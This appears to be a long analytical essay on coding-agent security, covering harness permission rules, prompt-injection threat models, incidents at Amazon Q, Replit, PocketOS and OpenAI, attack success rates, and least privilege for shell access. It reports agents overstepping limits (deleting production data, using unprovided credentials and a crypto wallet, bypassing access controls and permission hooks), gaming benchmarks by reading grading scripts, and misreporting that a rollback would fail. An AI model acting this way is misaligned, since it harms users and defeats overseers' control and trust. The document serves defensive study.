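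*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) presents a shell that tracks where an agent's data came from. Its threat model assumes that the attacker knows the system message, the tool descriptions and the models in use. The attacker can also tamper with some of the data that tools return and observe certain effects, such as a request to a server that the attacker controls, but can't directly see or alter the messages between the agent and its model. Most attackers who plant text in public repositories are in roughly this position. They can study the product for as long as they like, but they don't see the session in which it reads their text.

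### The same rule in two places

An agent fixing the failing date test doesn't need to open `.env`, where developers often keep passwords. The vendor could write in the system prompt, "Do not open files that contain passwords unless the user's task requires it." Or the developer could add a rule to the harness that stops the file-reading tool from opening `.env`.

Suppose an attacker has read both. The sentence in the prompt has an exception that depends on what the user's task requires. The model has to judge this from its input, some of which the attacker may have written. Having read the prompt, the attacker knows what condition a false account of the task has to meet and doesn't have to guess which account might work. Deleting the exception would help somewhat, but the model would still have to give the rule priority over everything else in its input, which models do imperfectly.

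The harness rule doesn't depend on that judgement. In the notation for the agent loop, the model reads the transcript *ctx* and proposes a call (*t*, **a**). Let *D* be the set of calls that the saved rules deny. The harness refuses the call whenever

(*t*, **a**) ∈ *D*

The attacker's text is part of the model's context, so it can change which call the model proposes. But it plays no part in checking that call against the deny list, so an attacker who has memorised the whole list still can't get a denied call through.

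Claude Code has three kinds of permission rules, according to Anthropic: a deny rule blocks a call, an ask rule requires confirmation, and an allow rule lets the call run. The harness checks them in that order and applies the first match, so an allow rule can't override a deny rule. Instructions in the prompt or in the project's `CLAUDE.md` file affect what the model attempts, but not what the harness permits. An exception for tasks that need a password can become an ask rule, so the developer decides instead of the model.

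A harness rule is this strong only if the attacker can't change *D*. If the rules are in a file the agent can edit, a planted instruction could lead the model to weaken them before it makes the forbidden call. The agent's own tools therefore shouldn't be able to change the rules.

The rule must also cover the shell, which is a separate path to the same files, according to guidance from the University of Vermont. If the rule names only the file-reading tool, knowing it does help the attacker, because it shows that the developer left out the shell. But even if the rule were hidden, anyone who happened to try the shell could still read the files.

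Broader rules leave fewer gaps. Anthropic distinguishes between blocking shell commands that match a pattern and denying the shell altogether. To block by pattern, the harness has to recognise each forbidden command. If the shell is denied, the harness removes the tool from the model's input, so the model can't run the date test either. To keep the shell and still protect the file, the developer needs a sandbox, whose limits the operating system enforces, according to a UT Austin lecture slide.

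Written rules are still useful after a system prompt leaks. Asking the model to run the tests before it finishes will usually improve the work, and asking it to leave password files alone may prevent some accidents. The problem is when a vendor or developer treats such a request as a security barrier.

Vendors seem to be relying less on such requests. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of the same harnesses about three months apart and found that rules for the agent's behaviour were moving from the prompt into configuration. This is progress if the harness itself enforces the new settings. If it only passes a setting to the model in the prompt, the setting is still a request, even if it has a switch in the settings menu.

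## How large is the danger on present evidence?

Developers spend time writing the rules in a harness, and a rule that is too strict stops an agent from doing legitimate work. Whether the protection is worth the trouble depends partly on how often coding agents cause harm. People often mix up three kinds of evidence on this question. Incident records show what has already gone wrong, reports of security flaws show what an attacker could have done, and tests measure how often an attack works when somebody tries it.

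### What has gone wrong so far

In July 2025 an attacker added hostile code to Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding extension for VS Code. The attacker used an access token from Amazon's automated build system, which AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) describes as "inappropriately scoped". A build system has to read source code, but this token also allowed changes to the code. Amazon's release process then automatically included the hostile code in version 1.84.0.

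According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), malicious code in the extension started Amazon's command-line agent and prompted it to wipe the computer and the user's cloud resources. The attacker didn't need to write a destructive program, because the agent could already run shell commands. The code reached customers, and only the attacker's mistake protected them. AWS found that a syntax error had kept the code from running, so no customer lost anything. AWS replaced the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

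The same month, an agent from Replit, a company that builds and hosts web applications, deleted the production database behind a live app. The app's owner, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, had ordered a freeze on changes. No attacker was involved. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit at the time used one database for previews, tests and the live app, so an agent working on a draft could also delete live data.

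Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but that he recovered the data by hand. The app was a demonstration with real data in it, and Lemkin put the loss at about 100 hours of work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Moving everyone over took much longer, and Replit's documentation gave 8 June 2026 as the shutdown date for the older shared database.

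A similar deletion in 2026 began with a credential that nobody had given the agent. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor for a routine task in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing). Cursor was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent deleted the production database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

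PocketOS kept its database with the hosting company Railway. According to Railway's account, which Abdelwahab gives in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token in a file on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a delete request. The token covered the whole account, although one limited to a single project or environment would have been enough. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design made the broadest token the easiest to create.

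Railway already kept data deleted through its website for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind, but its API deleted data immediately. Railway (2026) says the API has had the same delay since 1 May. Railway also recovered all of PocketOS's data, because it keeps separate backups off site. Limiting the agent's file tools would have done little here, because the agent needed to read only one short file to gain control of servers in another company's data centre.

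OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July, and the next day an ordinary delete command erased most of the files in the home folder of the investor Matt Shumer's Mac. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records that Shumer had asked for a clean-up in Codex's high-autonomy Ultra mode, and that a second agent, assigned to review the work, mistook the home folder for the one it should delete. Another user reported that the same model had run destructive tests against a production database.

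According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), most cases occurred in full-access mode, with neither a sandbox nor an automatic review of commands. He said the model tried to make a temporary folder by redefining the setting that holds the home folder's location, and mistakenly deleted the real home folder. Creating and removing a temporary folder requires write access only to that folder, but the agent could write to everything the user owned.

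OpenAI called cases of GPT-5.6 deleting user files extremely rare and counted "a handful", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. By 20 August it had changed Codex to check the target of a deletion first, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). The change should catch this mistake, but it probably can't catch every deletion because shell commands are hard to check.

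OpenAI also keeps a public list of misbehaviour by its own agents, which it began after one of them hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. By mid-October the list had 19 cases, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, a GPT-5.6 model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not provided and spent money from it to finish its task. In another, an unreleased model got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. A third model, which was supposed to look up public data for a dashboard, changed live internal systems.

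Forlini does not name the tools these models used, so the cases can't show how much the shell contributed. They do show agents using rights that their tasks did not require, especially open internet access. OpenAI has since cut that access during training and evaluation, and it now monitors all of this work for misbehaviour. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that six cases OpenAI had disclosed in September also involved unreleased models. Those cases included misused credentials and files that a model moved online. Laboratory conditions differ from a developer's ordinary work, and a model in training may be under unusual pressure to finish.

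Only the Amazon case involved an attacker. In the others, an agent trying to do its job had more access than the job required. The lasting damage was also fairly small. Lemkin and PocketOS got their data back, and Amazon's customers lost none. But PocketOS relied on Railway's off-site backups, and many small companies have no such backups.

### Flaws without known victims

Researchers find many faults before any criminal is known to have used them. AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (October 2025) that certain commands, including the search command `find`, could run without confirmation in its coding assistants. An attacker could exploit this only if the user had a chat open and the agent opened a malicious file.

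Two more general problems came to light in autumn 2026. Smith (2026) reported in *AI Coding Assistants' Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* that the browsers built into Cursor, Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop had flaws through which a malicious page could steal credentials or read local files. Four agents also installed plugins without checking that the code was the version a reviewer had approved. Constantin (2026) reported in *Plugin4Shell* on 21 September that Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed this, that Microsoft had not, and that Google would not fix it in Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product.

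Adding these reports to the incidents above would be a mistake, because the number of known flaws depends heavily on how many people are looking. A busy year for researchers can make a product seem more dangerous while it is getting safer. The reports do show that the harness has bugs of its own. The plugin flaw, for example, caused a failure during installation, which even the most careful model could not have prevented.

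### How often attacks work in tests

Liu and colleagues (2025) published the best-known early measurement in *"Your AI, My Shell"*. They prepared 314 attack texts covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods. They planted the texts in outside material that developers bring into their projects, such as shared files of coding rules, and tested whether two editors, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, would run the malicious commands. The highest success rate was 84%.

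That figure is still cited, but it is not a good guide to the current danger. The models tested are more than a year old, and an agent is most likely to follow instructions when they appear in a file of coding rules. The result did show that an attacker who could add text to such a file had a good chance of getting the agent to run a command.

Newer figures are much lower. Anthropic publishes a report, called a system card, with each major model. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for prompt injection in coding, compared with 2.09% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. The attacks were adaptive, meaning the attacker could revise the text after seeing it fail, and the test allowed 200 attempts at each scenario.

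How reassuring this is depends on what the percentage counts. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, a persistent attacker failed in all but about one scenario in 240. If it is the share of single attempts that worked, the picture is quite different. With independent attempts and the same odds each time, the chance of at least one success in 200 would be

1 − (1 − 0.0041)<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.56

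or better than even. For Opus 4.8 the same sum gives about 98.5%. Real attempts are not so tidy. Some scenarios probably resist everything while a few give way often, and that would bring the average down. Still, a success rate means little without the number of tries behind it.

Liu and colleagues tested complete editors with a fixed set of texts, while Anthropic used different scenarios and attackers who could adapt, so the drop from 84 to 0.41 doesn't mean that agents have become 200 times safer. It is still clear enough that they have become safer, and the evidence doesn't come only from Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, the more powerful counterpart of Fable 5, had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside firm.

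On the coding safety tests in the same card, Mythos 5 ranks between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, so a newer model is not always safer in this respect. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5, and its cards for Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September include further tests for prompt injection.

### If the danger is real, where are the victims?

The Amazon incident is the only attack among the cases above, and it failed. A sceptic could fairly say that security researchers have warned about prompt injection since 2022 and millions of developers now use coding agents every day, yet the predicted widespread thefts have not happened.

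OWASP's own data give this objection some support. Its 2026 list ranks prompt injection first, as earlier editions did, but that ranking reflects practitioners' judgement. OWASP acknowledges that prompt injection would not make the top ten if risks were ranked by raw incident counts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

OWASP attributes the gap to defensive effort: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the low count understates the risk. That could well be right, but the explanation would also fit a low count if the risk were small.

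It helps to split the count into its parts. Let *N* be the number of sessions in which an agent reads outside text, *a* the share of them in which that text contains an attack, *s* the chance that an attack succeeds, and *d* the chance that somebody notices a success and reports it. The expected number of incidents on record is then

*N* × *a* × *s* × *d*

*N* is certainly large, but the product can still be small. Defences may be keeping *s* low, which is OWASP's explanation. Or *a* may be low because few criminals attempt these attacks, perhaps because stolen passwords and ordinary malware still work well enough for them. It is also possible that *d* is low and agents are already leaking credentials without anyone noticing. Each possibility calls for a different response. If defences are keeping *s* low, dropping them would be foolish. If *a* is low, the danger could rise quickly once attackers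 take an interest, even if the software doesn't change.

There is some evidence that *d* is low. The owner of a deleted home folder will notice within minutes and may post about it publicly, as Shumer did. A copied access token is harder to notice because the original stays in place. Even OpenAI, which can read its models' written reasoning, took until August or September to learn of three of the four June incidents it disclosed in October, Forlini reports. An ordinary software company has far less information. The public record therefore probably overrepresents deletions relative to thefts, but we don't know by how much.

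Labels add to the confusion. When a planted instruction makes an agent reveal a password, whoever records the incident may file it under sensitive information disclosure, the second item on OWASP's list, where incidents and practitioners' concern match closely. The list also covers every sort of application, from customer-service chatbots to search tools, so its counts can't be read as a rate for coding agents. (Excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it should have, rose from sixth place to third, and that fits the cases above rather well.)

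Vendors could settle much of this by publishing how many sessions their agents ran, in how many of them a detector found planted instructions, and how often the agent then acted on those instructions. Until somebody does, the incident count supports neither the claim that prompt injection is the greatest danger to developers nor the claim that the danger is minor.

### Would a better model be enough?

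Even if prompt injection had never worked, Replit's agent would still have deleted Lemkin's database, and Cursor would still have found the token at PocketOS. An agent can resist strangers' instructions and still use poor judgement when carrying out its user's. The Amazon attack might also have succeeded, because the hostile prompt came from the extension itself and would have looked like the user's own request.

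Judgement is improving too, but it is hard to train completely. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model, OpenAI warned that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can hide a dangerous operation, and it trained that model to avoid destroying data. The later GPT-5.6 still deleted home folders. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, OpenAI had warned in the GPT-5.6 system card that the model could be too persistent and treat anything not forbidden as allowed.

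Greater ability can increase the danger. A weak agent stops at a login page, but the model that downloaded the hospital data worked around a block. The model that found the wallet, in its reasoning, described the funds as "effectively abandoned". Anthropic saw a milder form of this behavior in Mythos 5.1, which sometimes worked around broken permission hooks to complete a task. Persistence is also much of what makes these agents useful, since a developer whose date test keeps failing wants an agent that tries another approach.

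Then there is the sheer number of runs. The following figures are an illustration, and none of them is a measurement. A company has 200 developers, each of whom gives an agent 20 tasks a day on 250 days a year. That makes a million runs. Say that one run in 100,000 ends in a destructive mistake. With *n* runs and a failure rate of *p*, the expected number of mistakes is

*n* × *p* = 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10 a year

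A new model ten times as reliable brings this down to one mistake a year, with about a 37% chance of none. To get the yearly chance of a mistake below 1%, the company would need a failure rate of about one in 100 million.

No vendor could easily demonstrate a rate like that. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing a rate of one in 100 million would therefore take about 300 million clean runs on tasks like the company's own, and the vendor would have to repeat them for the next model. A test with 200 attempts per scenario is useful for comparing models, but it is far too small to demonstrate such a rate.

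Limits on the agent's rights work on a different part of the sum. They may leave the number of mistakes as it is and reduce the share, *r*, that reaches anything the company can't replace:

expected serious losses = *n* × *p* × *r*

If separate databases and narrower tokens reduce *r* from 1 to 0.1, the original ten losses a year fall to one, even with the same model. If the model is also ten times as reliable, they fall to one in ten years. The effects of the two measures multiply, so neither is a reason to neglect the other.

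The illustration optimistically treats mistakes as independent. Developers at one company tend to use the same model, the same settings and many of the same packages, so a single planted text or bad habit, like the one with temporary folders, can affect dozens of them in the same week. The average loss over many years may be the same, but the losses arrive together, so the people who would repair them have many to handle at once.

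The risk is much lower for someone who codes only at weekends. At the same failure rate of one in 100,000, a thousand tasks a year would lead to one destructive mistake per century on average, and a decent backup would let them recover from it. A robust model may well be enough protection for them, provided that the laptop holds no access token for a larger system.

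## What does least privilege require of a tool interface?

Limiting an agent's rights reduces the share of its mistakes that do lasting harm. The usual standard for such limits is least privilege, one of eight design principles for protecting stored information that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Universities still teach it. For example, Levchenko's computer security lecture *Principles* (2017) uses scans of the paper's original pages.

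The main purpose of least privilege is to limit the damage from an accident or error. Saltzer and Schroeder also pointed out that if few programs hold a privilege, there are fewer to examine when somebody suspects it has been misused.

Let *N* be the set of rights that a task needs and *G* the set that the agent gets. Least privilege asks for

*N* ⊆ *G*, with *G* ∖ *N* as small as possible

If a tool interface leaves out any access the task needs, the agent can't finish. Access beyond that doesn't help with the task, but the agent can misuse it by mistake or by following a planted instruction. The number of extra items is a poor measure of the risk, because one access token for a production server can matter more than a hundred thousand library files.

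Least privilege doesn't protect the things an agent needs access to for its task. An agent with permission to edit a date function can also edit it badly. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) examined 11 attacks on AI agents and classed four as breaches of least privilege. Most of the 11 involved an insecure flow of information, which is a separate problem.

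Three of the other principles matter for coding agents. Under fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless a listed condition allows it. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965, justify it by how people discover mistakes. If an administrator forgets an entry in a list of permitted actions, a user is soon refused and complains. A missing entry in a list of forbidden actions can go unnoticed for years because everything seems to work.

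Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. A harness that checks its file tools but not its shell doesn't meet this requirement. Saltzer and Schroeder were also suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, as coding agents do whenever a developer clicks "always allow", because circumstances may have changed since that check.

Security mechanisms should also be psychologically acceptable. According to a book chapter on Safari Books Online, this means they should not make a job harder than it would be without them. The chapter adds that people are more likely to misconfigure complicated mechanisms. A developer whose agent is repeatedly refused can usually find a setting that approves everything, so the strictest rules may not be the safest in practice.

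### Too much functionality, permission or autonomy

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* applies these ideas to language models. Excessive agency is the weakness that lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output cause damage, whatever made the model malfunction. OWASP traces it to excessive functionality (tools that can do more than the job requires), excessive permissions (accounts or tokens with too many rights) and excessive autonomy (serious actions that nobody confirms).

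In OWASP's example, a developer builds an assistant to summarise incoming email but picks a plugin that can also send messages. A malicious email tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. OWASP suggests a fix for each cause: a plugin that can only read mail, a login with read-only access, or a rule that the user must press "send".

The first two repairs differ because a read-only plugin with a full-access token is safe only while nothing else can reach the token. At PocketOS, the agent could reach an overly broad token.

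Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list of risks. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the advised remedies include giving the model fewer tools and giving each tool fewer functions and permissions.

OWASP also advises developers to avoid open-ended tools "where possible", such as those that run a shell command or fetch a URL. If an application has to write its output to a file, a tool that only writes files is safer than a shell, which would let the model run any other command too. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* makes the same recommendation to phone app developers, and contrasts a tool that reads one type of user setting with one that can "execute any shell command".

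This is sound advice for an app that writes a file or reads a setting, but it is harder to apply to a coding agent because running programs is part of the agent's job.

### What each restriction costs

The simplest restriction is to leave a tool out. The date task doesn't need web access, so the harness could omit the tool for fetching pages. But a task's requirements can change partway through. If the agent meets an unfamiliar date format and needs its documentation, the developer has to notice, add the tool and let the agent continue. OWASP also warns about tools that someone tried during development and then abandoned, but which the model can still call. An MCP server that a developer connected for a test may well still be connected months later.

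Separating read access from write access is an old idea. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a permission as a particular form of access, and gives reading as opposed to writing as its example. OWASP recommends that a tool that only reads from a database log in under an identity that cannot insert, update or delete. Microsoft's VS Code applies the distinction to approvals. According to its *Manage approvals and permissions*, permission to read a file does not include permission to edit it.

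The separation can also make an agent faster. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) marks each tool as read-only or not, and runs up to eight read-only calls at once because they can't interfere with one another. The separation requires more tools and settings, and people may read too much into the read-only label. Like Cline's sample code, this harness classifies fetching a web page as read-only.

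Typed parameters make a call easier to check. For example, a tool called `run_tests` might take one parameter, the name of a test file. The harness can confirm that the file is in the project's test folder and then start the test program itself. With a free-text command, it would first have to work out what the text means.

But someone has to write and maintain each typed tool, and the agent can't do anything the tools don't cover. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) had to build 60 typed tools to cover 174 office and programming tasks in a simulated company. A typed tool also limits only what the agent can request, so `run_tests` still executes whatever code the project contains.

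A harness needs to check where a file path leads before comparing it with a rule, because a path that seems to be inside the project can lead outside it. This can happen through a symbolic link, which is an entry in one folder that points to a file or folder somewhere else. The harness built by Fan and colleagues works out where each path leads and rejects any that leaves the project. It also refuses to overwrite a file that the agent hasn't read in the current session, and compares a fingerprint of the contents to detect whether someone else has changed the file since then. These checks add little overhead, but the path check gets in the way of projects that deliberately link to shared code elsewhere on the disk.

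Passwords and tokens are best kept out of the agent's process. If the agent has to comment on a ticket, a separate program can hold the token, accept the text of the comment and post it. The agent never has the token, so a planted instruction can't make the agent reveal it. OWASP adds that such a token should have the smallest scope that works, and that the service receiving the request should check the user's rights instead of relying on the model's judgement.

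Removing credentials from environment variables helps, but it doesn't protect credentials stored in files, which is where the token at PocketOS was. It will also stop some legitimate work. A test that connects to a database needs a login, so someone has to create a test database with its own account. That might take an afternoon, and people under deadline tend to reuse the login they already have.

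Finally, a designer can prefer actions that the developer can reverse. An edit under version control is easy to undo, and so is a deletion that only moves the file to a holding area, like the 48-hour delay that Railway extended to its API. This restriction uses storage and sometimes costs money, since a deleted server may still be billed while it exists. It doesn't help with disclosure at all. OWASP similarly notes that logging and limits on calls per minute don't prevent excessive agency but can reduce the damage from it.

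### The date test, with and without a shell

Suppose the project with the failing date test is written in Python, its libraries are already installed, and the developer runs tests with pytest. The table compares what the repair needs with what an unrestricted shell allows under the developer's account.

| Right | What the repair needs | What an unrestricted shell grants |
|---|---|---|
| Read files | The date function, its test, and the code and libraries they load | Every file the account can open, including other projects, private keys and saved passwords |
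| Change files | The file with the date function | Every file the account can change, including the test, other projects and the startup scripts of other programs |
| Run commands | pytest, on one test file | Every installed program, and any that the agent writes or downloads |
| Use the network | Nothing | Every address the laptop can reach, including servers inside the company |
| Use credentials | None | Every token in the environment or in a readable file, with whatever rights it carries elsewhere |
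| Control processes | The test run, so that the agent can stop it if it hangs | Every process that belongs to the developer |
| Leave something running | Nothing | Background programs and scheduled jobs that continue after the task |

The shell is designed to allow everything in the right-hand column. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through the command line, describes this breadth as the shell's appeal, because an agent can inspect folders, edit files, install software, start processes, read logs and reach remote systems through one textual interface.

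The middle column is a little too neat because it describes the task in hindsight. At the start, neither the developer nor the agent may know which file contains the fault. To find it, the agent has to search the whole project. The cause might be in a helper function that six other modules use, or in the test, if the company's customers are American and 4 March was the correct date.

A practical grant would therefore be wider. It might let the agent read the whole project, change the source folder and run pytest, but not use the network. The agent could then damage other source files, but version control can restore those. Keeping the tests read-only would stop the agent from deleting a failing test instead of fixing the code, though it would have to ask the developer when the test itself is wrong. This grant still excludes nearly everything in the right-hand column that would be hard to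 replace.

A vendor can't build such a grant into the product as a fixed setting, because it fits only one kind of task. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can choose the permissions in advance and others can inspect the code to see whether it needs them. An agent gets a new job with every message. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is finished. The agent needs permission only to open that page and write in the comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, which requires different permissions. By then the agent has also read text from strangers, which makes it a poor judge of its new permissions.

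### What a rule about commands can check

Most products let the developer write rules about commands rather than trying to work out which permissions each task needs. An allowlist names commands that may run without confirmation, and a denylist names commands that may not. A rule can match a command exactly or by prefix. With a prefix rule, approval of `npm run build` also covers the same command with further arguments.

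The editor Zed has one of the clearer systems. According to Zed's *Tool Permissions*, the user can write patterns for actions to always allow, always confirm or always deny. The order of priority is the same as in Claude Code, with denials first. If no pattern matches, Zed asks the user for confirmation. Built-in rules override all of these and block the recursive deletion of a few locations, such as the root of the disk, the home folder and the current folder.

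Zed has no other built-in rules. Its default settings file contains example rules that protect password files and private keys, but they have no effect until the user activates them. When no rule matches, Zed asks the user, which follows the principle of fail-safe defaults. Zed's quick-start example changes this fallback to "allow" for everything except the terminal, which is convenient but less safe.

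VS Code has a similar scheme with a few differences. It runs common read-only commands automatically and asks about risky ones such as `rm`, which deletes files. Users can mark further commands true or false. One call often contains several commands, so VS Code splits it into parts, *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>*k*</sub>. If *A* is the set of commands marked true and *B* the set marked false, the rules approve the call only when

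*c*<sub>*i*</sub> ∈ *A* and *c*<sub>*i*</sub> ∉ *B*, for every *i* from 1 to *k*

The rule still applies to a dangerous command that follows a harmless one. In VS Code, however, "false" only means that the user must confirm the command. A developer used to Zed's "always deny" might expect the editor to block it.

Both kinds of list are useful because they catch honest mistakes. The GPT-5.6 model that deleted a user's home folder made the kind of error that Zed's built-in rules are meant to catch. Those rules recognise several ways of writing the home folder's location, but whether they would have caught that command depends on how the model wrote it.

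The weakness of every rule of this kind is that it checks a command's text, which does not determine the command's effect.

The same command can execute different code from one run to the next, even without an attacker. Suppose an agent runs `pytest tests/test_dates.py` and the test fails. The agent edits the date function and reruns the command to test the change, which is what tests are for. The second run executes the edited code. A rule that approves the command has to approve both runs, and it can't take the edit into account.

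Let *E*(*c*, *σ*) be the set of effects of command *c* when the computer is in state *σ*, which includes the contents of every file. A rule that always allows *c* then grants

⋃ *E*(*c*, *σ*), taken over every state *σ* that can arise while the rule is in force

Permission to run a command covers everything the command could do given the files the agent can edit. For a command that prints the date, this is very little. But if the agent can edit the files that a test runner loads, those files could contain almost any program. Permission to edit the source folder and run the tests therefore lets the agent run arbitrary code with the developer's rights, though each permission looks modest on its own. Restricting the command pattern to one test file hardly changes this, since that file can import anything.

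Like Cline, Zed favours convenience here: its sample rules let `npm test` and `cargo test` (the equivalent for the language Rust) run without confirmation.

Zed's rules for file edits are firmer, because they match a path, and a resolved path settles which file will change.

Agents also write commands that are difficult to analyse. When Mak and colleagues gave models only a shell in their simulated company, the median call contained four commands, and 94% of calls combined or redirected commands or ran over several lines. On a second set of tasks, in banking, consulting and law, 68% of calls contained signs of loops or conditions, mostly inside short programs that the model had embedded in the command. Checking such a call against a rule means analysing a program, which is much harder than matching a name.

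VS Code's documentation describes automatic approval of commands as a best-effort convenience, "not a security boundary", and warns that its parser may miss parts of a command. It also says that the newer Copilot harness can approve read-only or already sandboxed commands before checking the user's rules, so one can run even if the user marked it false. Complete mediation would require the user's rule to apply every time, though approving these commands first may be a sensible way to reduce interruptions.

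Saltzer and Schroeder's worry about reusing the result of an earlier permission check applies to saved approvals. In VS Code, a developer can approve a command prefix for all future sessions. If that prefix covers the project's build command, the saved rule keeps allowing the build to run even if the build script changes every week, although the developer approved only the version that existed that day.

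### The case for keeping the shell

A programmer could fairly object that a coding agent needs the shell. Programmers compile, test, search, compare versions and read logs from a terminal, and an agent that can't do so is a much weaker assistant. Good evidence supports this view.

SWE-bench is a set of tests built from real faults in open-source projects. In its "Bash Only" category, the model gets the Bash shell and no other tools, and runs in a very small harness called mini-SWE-agent. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a ranking from 1 September, Claude Opus 5 with this harness solved 97.0% of the tasks, at an average cost of $1.29. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark, and the scores are too close to the ceiling to identify the best model, but they show that a strong model needs only a shell for this kind of repair.

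Fan and colleagues gave four models either a shell alone or a shell with seven typed tools for reading, writing, searching and fetching, and kept the rest of the harness the same. With the shell alone, the weakest model, Nemotron-3 30B, fell from a 25.2% success rate on SWE-bench Verified to 10.2%, partly because it kept calling tools that it had learned in training but no longer had. The strongest Nemotron, with 550 billion parameters, improved from 65.8% to 69.4% with the shell alone, and its cost per task fell from $2.33 to $1.11. It could combine what otherwise took several calls into one shell command.

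The fourth model, Mistral Medium 3.5, is an exception to this pattern. With only the shell, its score on the same benchmark dropped from 68.6% to 45.4%, and a third of those runs ended without a single edit. On Terminal-Bench, whose tasks take place mostly on the command line, it did better with the shell alone (43.8% against 37.1%). So typed tools can still help a capable model, depending on its training and the task.

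Since both arms of this experiment included a shell, it can't show what happens when a designer takes the shell away. Mak and colleagues did test that, with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the simulated company, which covers programming as well as office work, the average scores were:

| Interface | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typed tools only | 44.9% | 45.3% |
| Programs that may call only the typed tools | 52.9% | 45.1% |
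| Shell only | 69.4% | 67.1% |
| Shell and typed tools | 67.2% | 66.3% |

Removing the shell lowered scores by more than 20 points, and the gap was widest in software engineering. On the banking, consulting and legal tasks, the difference was about 5 to 7 points. Working with the shell also took fewer tokens, so it cost less.

The second row of the table is a compromise called programmatic tool calling. The model writes a short program with loops and conditions, but every action in it must go through an approved tool. This keeps the list of possible actions fixed and uses fewer tokens than separate calls. For GPT-5.5, it recovered none of the lost score. Mak and colleagues recommend programmatic tool calling where security or compliance rules require a fixed list, and the shell alone where an organisation can isolate whatever the agent executes.

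Part of the gap may reflect the limits of the catalogue. The researchers wrote the 60 tools themselves, and they don't cover everything that the company's services can do. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) gives a reason to suspect this. It compared agents that had many narrow tools with agents that had a terminal, then added an agent with no shell or files and a single flexible tool for sending requests to a service. That agent closed nearly all of the gap between the other two. On those tasks, most of the terminal's advantage apparently came from being able to send any request, and little from access to a computer.

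This finding is encouraging for work that consists of requests to a service, although an agent without a shell needs a separate turn for each record in a bulk change. A tool that can send any request is still open-ended in OWASP's sense, so the real limit is the token it uses. A read-only token makes the tool read-only too. The finding is less helpful for code, because a request to an outside service will not show whether the date function on the developer's laptop now passes its test.

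The evidence for giving agents a shell is therefore strong, and OWASP's advice to avoid one "where possible" does not rule one out. But the benchmarks support narrower access than many developers give their agents.

Fan and colleagues ran each task in its own container, an isolated environment with its own files. In the banking, consulting and legal tasks, they also limited which files the shell could reach and how long it could run, and they removed sensitive environment variables. The agents did not have access to the years of private files and saved logins on a developer's laptop. Their scores support letting an agent run commands, but not letting those commands open a developer's private keys, because the test environments contained none.

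Mak and colleagues also found that agents used surplus shell rights to bypass their assigned work. During development, some agents extracted the answers from the benchmark's grading scripts, which were in a public repository. Others were supposed to contact simulated co-workers and ask them questions, but instead read the files that controlled those co-workers. The agents did this without any attacker suggesting it, because the shell gave them a shorter route to their goal.

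The researchers blocked network access to the repository and encrypted the co-workers' files rather than trying to ban the commands involved. These protections work however an agent phrases its command. The researchers then ran the experiment with the shell still available, and the shell still performed best.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe a similar choice for agents that operate a browser. A rule about clicks is useless, because a click at the same point on the screen might order a book or close an account. The ceLLMate system instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website, where the action has a definite meaning regardless of which button the agent pressed. For a shell, the equivalent place is the boundary between a running process and the operating system, where the process must request each file and network connection.

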